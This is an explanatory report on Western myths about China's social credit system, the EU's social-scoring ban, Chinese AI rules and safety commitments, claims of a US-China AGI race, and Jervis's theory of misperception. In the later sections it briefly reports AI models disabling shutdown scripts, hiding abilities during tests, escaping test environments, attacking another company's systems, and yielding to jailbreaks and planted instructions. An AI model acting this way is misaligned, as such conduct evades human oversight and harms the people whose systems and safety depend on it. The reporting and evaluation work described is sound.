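On 4 October 2018, US Vice President Pence set out the Trump administration's case against Beijing in a speech at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank (*On the Administration's Policy toward China*, Pence 2018). He said that by 2020 China's rulers aimed to have "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life", which he called the "social credit score" (the whole passage is in the Tibet Post's *US Vice President warns world about China's true nature, bravely raises Tibet*). He then quoted a line about "making it hard for the discredited to take a single step" from what he called the programme's official blueprint.

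Pence described an aim and did not claim that the system already existed. Chinese officials do use slogans as sweeping as the one he quoted. But that slogan is about making life difficult for people who break trust, which in practice has mostly meant people on blacklists. It does not mention a score or cover every facet of life.

Pence spoke about social credit alongside internet censorship, religious persecution and the detention of as many as one million Uyghurs in Xinjiang. His audience heard about a largely imaginary programme together with real and much graver abuses. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, quoted his description of social credit as "Orwellian" in its summary of the speech, immediately before covering the treatment of religious minorities.

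Daum thought this mixture did harm. He argued that people have only so much outrage and that it should go to the right targets. He added that seeing how badly some journalists covered social credit made it hard for him to believe their reports on more important Chinese matters that he knew less about. If other readers reacted the same way, the false story about social credit made accurate reports on China less credible.

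The speech shows that the story had reached the top of the American government, but not that it changed American policy. Social credit took up a few sentences in a long speech that also dealt with trade, military rivalry and Taiwan, and the administration would have had many complaints about China without it.

Some European politicians and commentators went further than Pence. Brussee collected statements from parliamentary debates and online commentary, including claims that anyone whose score drops to 950 "will be subject to re-education" and that the system is "the beginning of slavery".

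### Where the errors came from

One source of error is translation. The Chinese word behind "credit" is *xinyong*, which can also mean trust. The credit reporting that lenders use has a different name, *zhengxin*. English speakers tend to call both "credit", so a policy about whether people and firms keep their obligations sounds like a bank's credit score extended to the whole of life. Even the central bank's credit reports contained no score when Daum described them in 2018. They listed a person's debts, obligations and assets, and left lenders to draw their own conclusions. The comparison with Western credit scores does have some basis, since FICO in the United States and Schufa in Germany helped to inspire the Chinese system, according to Brussee.

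People abroad also mistook a plan for a description of a system that already existed, or was certain to exist by 2020, when the plan's period ended. The Diplomat's *China's Social Credit System*, published a few months after that deadline, describes a "disjointed mix" of national goals, regional trials and scattered data collection. It also cites a MERICS count of official documents from 2003 to 2020, which mostly concerned business regulation. Companies made up 73.3 percent of the targets they mentioned, and individuals only 10.3 percent.

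Local trials caused similar confusion. Shanghai had an app that gave residents a score. Using it was voluntary and a low score had no consequences, but it was easy to mistake for an early version of a national scheme. The city's regulation on social credit didn't mention the app, and Daum described it as a publicity stunt at worst and an educational device at best. He would not have been surprised to see something similar across the country, but he doubted that a universal score with serious consequences would be useful to anyone. For example, a diner who wants to know whether a restaurant is clean isn't helped by a high score that the chef earned partly by visiting his grandmother.

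Daum went too far in correcting the story. He said in 2018 that the city schemes never imposed real punishments for low scores or punished people for legal behavior, but Rongcheng took points off for extravagant weddings and could withdraw subsidies.

China's list of people who had defaulted on court judgments made the story of a citizen score more convincing. Daum says people often mistake this list for the entire social credit system. Reports that China had stopped millions of people from buying plane tickets were true, and a reader who had already heard about a citizen score would naturally assume that those people had scored badly.

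Chinese officials encouraged the exaggeration too. Daum argues that they have an interest in overstating how much data they can collect and analyse, just as they overstate what their cameras and facial recognition can do, because they want people to expect to be caught. Their claims are therefore poor evidence for the myth, and a foreign journalist could quote them accurately and still mislead readers about what the system could do.

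Daum suspects the social credit story was so popular because people in the West were becoming anxious about their own data and did not know where it went. Brussee thinks many people who bring up social credit are using it as a metaphor, either for a technological threat at home or for China as the opposite of "us". In an essay for Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, Daum warns that the caricature of China can make people complacent, since almost any surveillance at home looks acceptable next to it.

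### How common the story was

Researchers have done little to measure how common the story was. The closest thing to a content analysis is a student thesis, *The invisible surveillance* (Rosier, 2018), which used social credit as a case study of how newspapers in the European Union and the United States wrote about China as a surveillance state. It cannot show whether the coverage improved after 2018.

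Nobody seems to have reliably counted how many Western articles described a national score or called the system Orwellian, so the share that did is uncertain. A good count would sample articles from several countries and years and have at least two people classify each one separately. They would have to distinguish claims that China already scores everyone from claims that it plans to, and both from accurate reports about Rongcheng.

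The available assessments of Western coverage come mostly from its critics, who may notice bad articles more than good ones. China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China's Social Credit System* (2018) found sensational exaggerations or smaller misunderstandings in much of the coverage. Fair Observer's *Reassessing China's Social Credit System* (2019) called Western condemnation of the system nearly unanimous. But it was discussing a new Wired article that set out both the Western and the Chinese view, which suggests that some journalists were reconsidering.

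Other coverage changed little. Wilhelm's *Why China's 'Orwellian' Social Credit Scheme Enjoys Domestic Support* described the system fairly accurately, as a way to judge people and businesses by whether they comply with laws and regulations, but its headline still used Pence's word, "Orwellian". Readers who saw only the headline would have learned the myth. Finding out how many people read further, and whether they believed what they read, would take surveys rather than counts of articles.

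### The European Union's ban on social scoring

The image of the citizen score reached European lawmakers. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, with a short list of banned uses that included social scoring by public authorities. The draft referred to systems that judge people's "trustworthiness", a word that also appears throughout Chinese policy on social credit.

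The Act does not mention China, but a senior official who promoted it did. In *Artificial intelligence* (2023), Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, gave social scoring as an example of a risky use of AI and wrote, "China uses it to control individuals." He said China classified, evaluated and monitored its citizens with data captured without their knowledge, and that the Commission was proposing to ban "this type" of AI in Europe.

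Genicot's *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* concludes that China "explicitly inspired" the ban, relying mainly on Breton's statement. The conclusion is plausible, but the statement came two years after the draft and was based on a newspaper interview. It shows how Breton explained the ban to the public, which may differ from what the drafters discussed in 2021. The article also shows how persistent the story is, because it acknowledges that the reality in China is more nuanced, yet it too describes the 2014 plan as a project to rate every citizen.

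Europeans had their own reasons to worry about scoring. Genicot describes GAMIN, a system that the French health ministry designed in 1970 to find children who might need medical or social help. It used doctors' certificates and facts such as the parents' occupation, and its results could lead to a child being placed in special education. It flagged children from the poorest families more often than others. The resulting criticism helped produce a 1978 French law that banned basing decisions about people solely on automated profiles. The EU later adopted a similar rule in its data protection law, so it might well have restricted social scoring even without the Chinese example.

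During the negotiations the ban moved further from its supposed Chinese model. Europe's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to extend it to private companies, and the member states and the European Parliament agreed. The EESC, a committee that advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, wanted the same extension, but it cited China, where it said the government could even deny people public services. Bertuzzi, a journalist who followed the talks, wrote more cautiously that social scoring was in use "in parts of China". Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023) argued for a broad ban because scoring systems were already operating in several European countries, including France.

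The final text, Article 5(1)(c), covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The law bans such a system if the resulting score leads to either of two kinds of bad treatment:

- treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from
- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

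For example, a city could not use AI to score residents on their online comments and then move low scorers down the housing waiting list. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that officials must assess each case on its facts.

Many ordinary scores remain legal under the EU's ban on social scoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a bank may still use AI to score borrowers on relevant financial data if the treatment is justified and proportionate. The law classes such scoring as high-risk, so the bank must meet requirements such as human oversight and data quality. Genicot argues that the ban could still matter in Europe because the same score can be legal for one purpose and illegal for another.

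The EU's ban on social scoring would barely affect most of the real Chinese system. A court can record that a company has ignored a judgment without using AI, and the record is not a score. Rongcheng's original scheme is closer to what the ban covers, because it penalised people over unrelated behaviour, but much of it ran without AI. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that some critics thought the EU might be targeting "a phantom", while civil society groups complained that the draft ban was too weak.

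A mistaken picture of China probably helped put this ban into European law. The ban could still be worth having, because a democratic government can also score people unfairly, as GAMIN shows. But it isn't evidence that misperceptions of China changed a decision on catastrophic AI risk, since it deals only with unfair treatment by whoever uses the AI.

### China joins a pledge against social scoring

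In November 2021 China joined in adopting UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that every member state adopted it, and Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* names China among them. The United States was not a member at the time.

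English-language media "scoffed" at China's support for a UNESCO recommendation to ban social scoring, according to Trivium China's *Isn't it AIronic* (2021). Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), which summarizes a Politico article and keeps its headline, repeats the claim that Beijing uses the practice "to score Chinese citizens based on their perceived trustworthiness". Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge of the recommendation, was more diplomatic. She told reporters that such technologies were invasive and infringed human rights, but did not single out any country, according to South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*.

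The record of the negotiations gives no sign that China resisted the sentence on social scoring. Government experts met in April and June 2021 and spent 12 days between those meetings on more than 300 amendments. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), Global Partners Digital, which followed the talks, welcomed the mention of social scoring and mass surveillance as an addition to the final text. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) lists the countries that asked for their concerns to be recorded. Russia and Iran appear repeatedly, and Britain, Japan and Singapore also appear, but China does not. The report doesn't mention social scoring either, so it cannot show who proposed the sentence or whether China argued about it informally.

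China also gave up very little. At Russia's suggestion, the negotiators added that states would apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis", wording that appears in UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A later UNESCO publication records that the members adopted the final version by acclamation, so no country had to cast an individual vote. Joining in is therefore weak evidence that a government intended to change anything.

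On social scoring, though, China had little to change, since it had no national score to abolish and had already told cities to stop penalising residents with points. The other half of the sentence is much harder to reconcile with Chinese practice, given the police platform in Xinjiang. Politico's headline writers mocked China over the promise it could most easily keep. Someone who checked China's compliance against the popular picture of social credit would look for a national score, find none, and might never ask about Xinjiang.

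## Claims about China's AI rules compared with the record

Three claims about Chinese AI are common in American policy debates: that China puts no limits on it, that the state directs all of it, and that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). American officials who believe all three have little reason to discuss safety with China.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes a prominent version of each claim. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI by saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". OpenAI told the Trump administration that American AI must prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. In 2017,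 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project".

Sacks and OpenAI mostly implied their claims. Sacks, for example, did not say that China has no AI rules, but his argument is weak if China has many.

### Whether China limits AI

China restricts AI, contrary to the claim that it puts no limits on the technology. Since 2021, Chinese regulators have issued binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (images, sound and video that AI makes or alters), generative AI and AI companions, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach. Regulators write a narrow rule for each new problem and rely on older cybersecurity and personal data laws for the rest.

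Algorithm filing is the oldest of the main tools. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must file its algorithm and a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares this with Biden's order, which required American developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The American requirement depended on a rough measure of how capable a model might be, while the Chinese one depends on how much influence a service might have over the public.

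According to Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, a company must file a generative model, such as a chatbot, with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards before launching it in China. Under a standard in force since November 2025, the company filters its training data and writes at least 2,000 test questions. It updates the questions every month and uses them to check the model's answers against 31 listed risks.

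Any safety researcher would recognise some of these risks, but violations of "core socialist values" come first. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats Taiwan's move to democracy as "undermining national unity". Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's named a few but also praised the government.

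Companies must also label AI-generated content, partly with hidden identifiers that let officials trace its source. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, mainly because of the labelling rules. The CAC penalised several apps, including the video editor Jianying (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026).

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and less to address privacy, discrimination and jobs. The rules are starting to cover more kinds of harm. When the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed rules on AI companions in late 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called them a significant expansion because they dealt with addiction and psychological harm. The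 final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

Ten government bodies issued another set of rules in April 2026, which require companies, universities and research institutes to put AI projects through an ethics review before starting them. According to the introduction to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, reviewers must confirm that the technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

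These rules leave a gap in addressing catastrophic risk. Model filing applies when a company launches a service, so it does little about a model that a laboratory trains and uses only internally. Ethics reviews come earlier, but their strictness depends on standards that official institutes are still writing.

China also has no general AI law. AI Safety in China reported that the revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI but adds no legal requirements. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted a general law, while two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that it was too early for one. The government may now be moving toward legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes plans for safety standards that would apply from the development stage and for legislation to accompany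 them, but gives no date for either.

Sacks's argument does not hold in general, because Chinese companies need official clearance to release a chatbot and American companies do not. He would be harder to rebut if he argued only that Chinese law so far does little to stop a company from developing a dangerous model.

### Whether the state directs Chinese AI

OpenAI's phrase "CCP-built" is closer to the truth. The Party decides what Chinese models may say about politics, and this shows in tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the company Moonshot, was highly censored in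 Chinese.

The state also sets economic goals. In 2025 the State Council called for AI to reach 70 percent of China's economy and society within two years. Companies have reason to please the government because it can refuse to clear their products.

But companies also resist the government, and sometimes win. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* reports that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data for a national credit scoring scheme. Officials also changed the AI companion rules between the draft and final versions in ways that suited industry. They narrowed the rules from all human-like AI to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", and dropped a requirement that a person take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal.

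Companies also help write the rules. Alibaba and Huawei, among others, contributed to China's main AI safety framework. This could mean that the state has recruited them or that they influence the state, and it is probably some of both.

The claim that the state directs all AI is therefore partly true. The Party sets political limits that no company can ignore, but companies seem to choose most of what they build. OpenAI's phrase exaggerates real controls, as does the myth of the citizen score.

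### What China has done about frontier risks

Official Chinese warnings about losing control of AI go back at least to July 2023, when China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that the technology must not become "a runaway wild horse". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes the speech. In September 2024 the standards committee TC260 described the danger in more detail in its first AI Safety Governance Framework, published under the CAC's guidance. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the committee wrote that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

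TC260 expanded the framework in September 2025. Version 2.0 warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes excluding sensitive data on these subjects from training. It also suggests addressing loss of control with "circuit breakers" that people could use in extreme situations. Other parts lack detail; Sheehan and Singer find the measures on open models, which anyone can download and modify, "unsatisfying" because they amount to telling developers to assess flaws more thoroughly.

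TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, is more specific about danger. Its preface describes AI as already beginning to improve itself and raises the question of whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The committee cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. It calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk, and on the same page makes promoting innovation the first priority.

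None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use version 3.0 as a yardstick when they judge companies. Four months after the first version, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and the standards on content labelling are now in force. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. The guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour.

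In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that closely follow those companies from around the world made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. DeepSeek was not among the signatories when the group renewed and slightly expanded its commitments in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported later in 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy everywhere, and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them.

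China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). MIRI says it began in June 2025, but AI Frontiers, The Wire China and AI Safety in China all place the launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which is almost certainly right. The June date may come from a Carnegie paper about the association that MIRI cites, which was published that month.

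CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, based at Tsinghua University. Its leaders include the former diplomat Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. When AI Frontiers examined it, it had no staff, budget or Chinese-language website of its own. Its work is mostly dialogue with foreigners. One of its members, Shanghai AI Lab, does more technical work. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as deception and help with weapons.

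It is unclear how much priority officials give these dangers. CAICT, a state think tank, rated loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority" because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely soon, according to AI Safety in China. That rating came before version 3.0 of the framework, which describes the dangers in more worried terms.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues compared the two countries' policies by reading 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. The documents included laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people.

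The researchers went through the documents line by line and marked 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two of them then separately judged how closely the countries agreed on each topic, and settled differences between their judgments by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | lack of transparency for users, poor reliability | using AI to improve safety, consulting different groups |
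| Moderate | lack of robustness, bias, models that people cannot explain, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | privacy | risk assessments, disclosure of information, limits on data or computing power, liability, pilot projects |

The countries agree most on subjects that hardly anyone would dispute. On dangerous capabilities, they often use similar words for different concerns. CAICT tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much AI would add to what someone could already find online. Chinese documents also contained much less about models copying themselves or escaping control.

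This method shows what governments and companies wrote, not what they did. The researchers did not calculate how often different readers would have marked a passage the same way. The American half also depends heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump has since repealed.

The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and both countries' approaches have changed since. TC260 deleted a mention of chemical and biological weapons from a draft standard that year, then included the subject in its 2025 framework. A new comparison might find more concern about catastrophic risk in Chinese documents and less in official American ones.

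### Whether China is racing to build AGI

ÓhÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He accepts that China and the United States compete, but disputes that China's government is sprinting towards AGI to gain lasting dominance over the United States. He thinks the idea is dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, and a co-author argue in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national target. The AI+ plan of 2025, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to use AI in factories, hospitals and offices to help an ageing country with a slowing economy. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

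Spending also suggests that China has no state project to build AGI. Transformer notes that Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which such a project would require. This is better evidence than the wording of the AI+ plan, because a government can leave a secret project out of a public document more easily than it can hide enormous data centres.

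Some of the evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", so the government no longer ignores the subject. But the wording is cautious, and the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI, without the American connotation of a machine that changes history. Chinese advisers may have doubted in 2025 that very advanced AI was near, but the warning about self-improvement in this year's framework suggests that some have changed their minds.

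Low spending is also ambiguous because American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, which might spend far more if they could buy them.

Chinese models are close enough to the frontier to make a race conceivable. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* adds that the gap may be growing, because American companies are using AI to develop their next models faster.

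In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking. One test simulated an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the top two finished six and seven times out of ten. In another test, the best American models managed the most serious kind of break-in on about 20 of 41 software flaws, while Kimi K3 managed it on none.

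These results measure the capabilities of Chinese companies and don't establish their government's goals. A country can be eight months behind because it is racing and losing, or because it isn't racing but its companies copy quickly.

No public evidence supports Altman's 2017 claim that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI. One of the officials he spoke to later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. Public sources cannot establish whether China's leaders privately share that aim, but their known plans and spending make a crash programme unlikely.

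### Who gains from the race story

American companies have cited the race with China when asking for many different things. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan, including when it asked for looser copyright rules.

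Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that people attach the word China to a proposal to get it approved.

The idea of an AI race with China has been used to support different policies. Anthropic argues that the United States must stay ahead and should therefore sell China fewer advanced chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Biden's officials used the race to justify restricting exports, and Trump's used it to justify cutting regulation.

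A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it. Some people who warn about China would gain nothing from being believed, and those who dispute that there is a race have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported research groups that helped shape Biden's China policy. But the interests of those who do stand to gain explain why the claim could spread so widely on so little evidence about Chinese intentions.

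### Taking Chinese promises at face value

People who reject the claim that China is reckless and leaves AI unregulated can make the opposite mistake, and Colville argues that many Western safety researchers do. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". He also criticises Singer for seeing a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers in the December 2024 commitments.

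MIRI's memo collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists, such as Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to "forestall loss of control". MIRI says only that these statements signal a willingness to coordinate, which is fair. But the memo includes no tests of Chinese models and no evidence on whether companies kept their promises, so a reader who saw nothing else would form far too favorable a view of AI safety in China.

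Colville's case rests partly on the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". Officials use it for political control as well as for preventing accidents. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the commitments helped write the standard that puts violations of socialist values at the top of its list of risks. These companies probably have both meanings in mind when they promise *anquan*.

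He also doubts the motives behind the official framework. An expert commentary published with version 2.0 said the framework would help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for domestic use. They point out that TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting that would have given it a bigger foreign audience, and that the first version led to actual Chinese standards. These accounts are compatible, since a standard that makes products safer can also make them easier to sell.

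China's diplomacy shows a similar mixture. A *Nature* opinion article urged other governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) notes that others see the organization as a rival to US-led efforts.

In a second essay for the China Media Project, Colville proposes measuring Chinese promises against "observable safety failures". He tried to get dangerous instructions from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a trick that people were already using on ChatGPT three years earlier. Both models explained how to make fentanyl and anthrax. When he tried the same prompts on ChatGPT, OpenAI closed his accounts.

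That was an informal test of two models, but a larger test by CAISI in September 2025 had similar results. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

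CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to win, and the commerce secretary used the results to say that American AI "dominates". Still, the difference is very large, and DeepSeek reported in its own technical papers that people could bypass its safeguards up to three times as often as those of competing models.

Newer Chinese models also have problems. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to break into systems during the July 2026 tests. This result doesn't show that it was less safe than its American competitors, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. In August, Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

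Releasing models openly makes such weaknesses harder to fix. TC260's latest framework acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. Yet open models are central to China's industrial strategy, and Xi has promised to share more of them with the world. Colville expects China to put that strategy ahead of safety whenever the two conflict. He cites self-driving cars as a warning. China has safety standards for them, but a test car from Hello Auto, a new company that had announced plans for 70,000 vehicles, ran over two pedestrians.

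Chinese researchers are fairly open about the failures of AI models in general. Concordia AI's database lists more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors between April 2023 and November 2025. In one recent study, researchers from a Beijing university and the state-owned company China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks they could finish only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Companies publish less about the dangers of their own products, as their record on the Seoul commitments shows.

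Colville's standard is good, but it has to apply to both countries. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate because more restricted American models were less useful. Safety failures are also weak evidence of whether a government would cooperate. A country whose companies struggle to make their models safe might have more reason to want help.

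The optimists are right that Chinese officials now write seriously about catastrophic risk. Clark's claim that China cares about the same risks is only partly true, because China's binding rules still put the Party's political control first. Nobody outside the leadership can say whether it would accept slower development for safety. As of September 2026, China had not proposed putting independent monitors inside its AI companies. Its standards let developers commission outside assessments, but foreigners can test only the models Chinese companies choose to release.

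## What game theory and theories of misperception predict

The belief in a citizen score and the belief that the Chinese state directs all AI both rest on mistaking many separate bodies for one. The American political scientist Jervis described this mistake in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), where he proposed that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". He repeated the point in a 1976 book, according to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide.

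### Why a rival looks more centralised than it is

Jervis's main explanation is unfamiliarity. Officials have watched departments in their own government bargain, misunderstand each other and ignore instructions, but they see only the results of a rival's decisions. So they look for a rational plan behind those results, although they know that no such plan would explain their own policies. People also dislike admitting that an event doesn't fit their theory, so they interpret accidents to fit it.

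The same misperception occurs within countries. Jervis notes that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tend to think the other party is more disciplined than their own. In labour disputes, each side may wrongly believe that the other takes its orders from headquarters.

This error can make a conflict worse. In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious.

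The belief in a single score fits Jervis's hypothesis well. Foreigners saw court travel bans, Rongcheng's points and Alibaba's shopping scores, and inferred one plan. Few Americans would infer the same about their own country, because they know that credit scores, court orders and airline loyalty points come from different organisations. Unfamiliarity was one cause of the mistake, and Chinese officials' exaggeration of the system was another.

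Once people hold such a picture, new facts may not change it. Jervis's first hypothesis is that decision-makers fit new information into what they already believe. He cites an experiment in which people looked at playing cards with the suit colours reversed. They took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards.

Jervis doesn't think it is always irrational to fit new evidence into existing beliefs. Evidence about another state is usually ambiguous and may be deliberate deception, so nobody can revise a theory every time a fact fits badly. He points out that Winston Churchill was right about Hitler but no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain, since both men interpreted each piece of news to fit what they already believed.

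Another of Jervis's hypotheses is that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Some officials consider suspicion part of their job, and assuming the worst feels safe. People who don't see themselves as a threat also find it hard to believe that anyone fears them. Jervis bases this hypothesis on his impression of historical cases, not a count of them. He also warns that a government might not gain by correcting the tendency, because trusting an enemy by mistake could do much more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

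### Spirals and deterrence

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. For example, a government might build an AI model to find and repair flaws in its own networks, but the same model could help it break into foreign ones. A rival can't be sure which use the government intends, so it builds a similar model, and the first government feels less safe than before.

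In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis compared two models of how conflicts get worse. In the spiral model, each side arms out of fear and takes the other's arming as proof of hostility. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state takes concessions as a sign of weakness and demands more. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, misperception is central to both models because in each, governments adopt policies that lead to war when they wrongly expect the other side to comply.

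The two models imply opposite policies. Threats will make a frightened rival arm faster, so it needs reassurance, while reassurance will encourage an aggressive rival, so it needs to face a credible threat. Jervis applies this to Iran and North Korea in a later essay, *Psychology and Security*. He argues that if conciliation could end their nuclear programmes, sanctions and threats would probably strengthen their wish for nuclear weapons by confirming that the United States was a menace.

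A government that knows both models still has to work out which one applies. In 1968 Jervis argued that the real disagreement between the two camps in the Cold War debate was about what the Soviet Union wanted, not about values, methods or how international politics works. He criticised the spiral theorists for assuming, with little or no evidence, that Moscow mainly wanted to keep what it had.

Arguments about AI and China are often disagreements about Beijing's motives, between people who could agree on everything in Jervis's book. Those who think Beijing is afraid of falling behind will expect American export controls to make it more suspicious of safety talks, while those who think it wants to dominate will expect it to see any relaxation of the controls as weakness.

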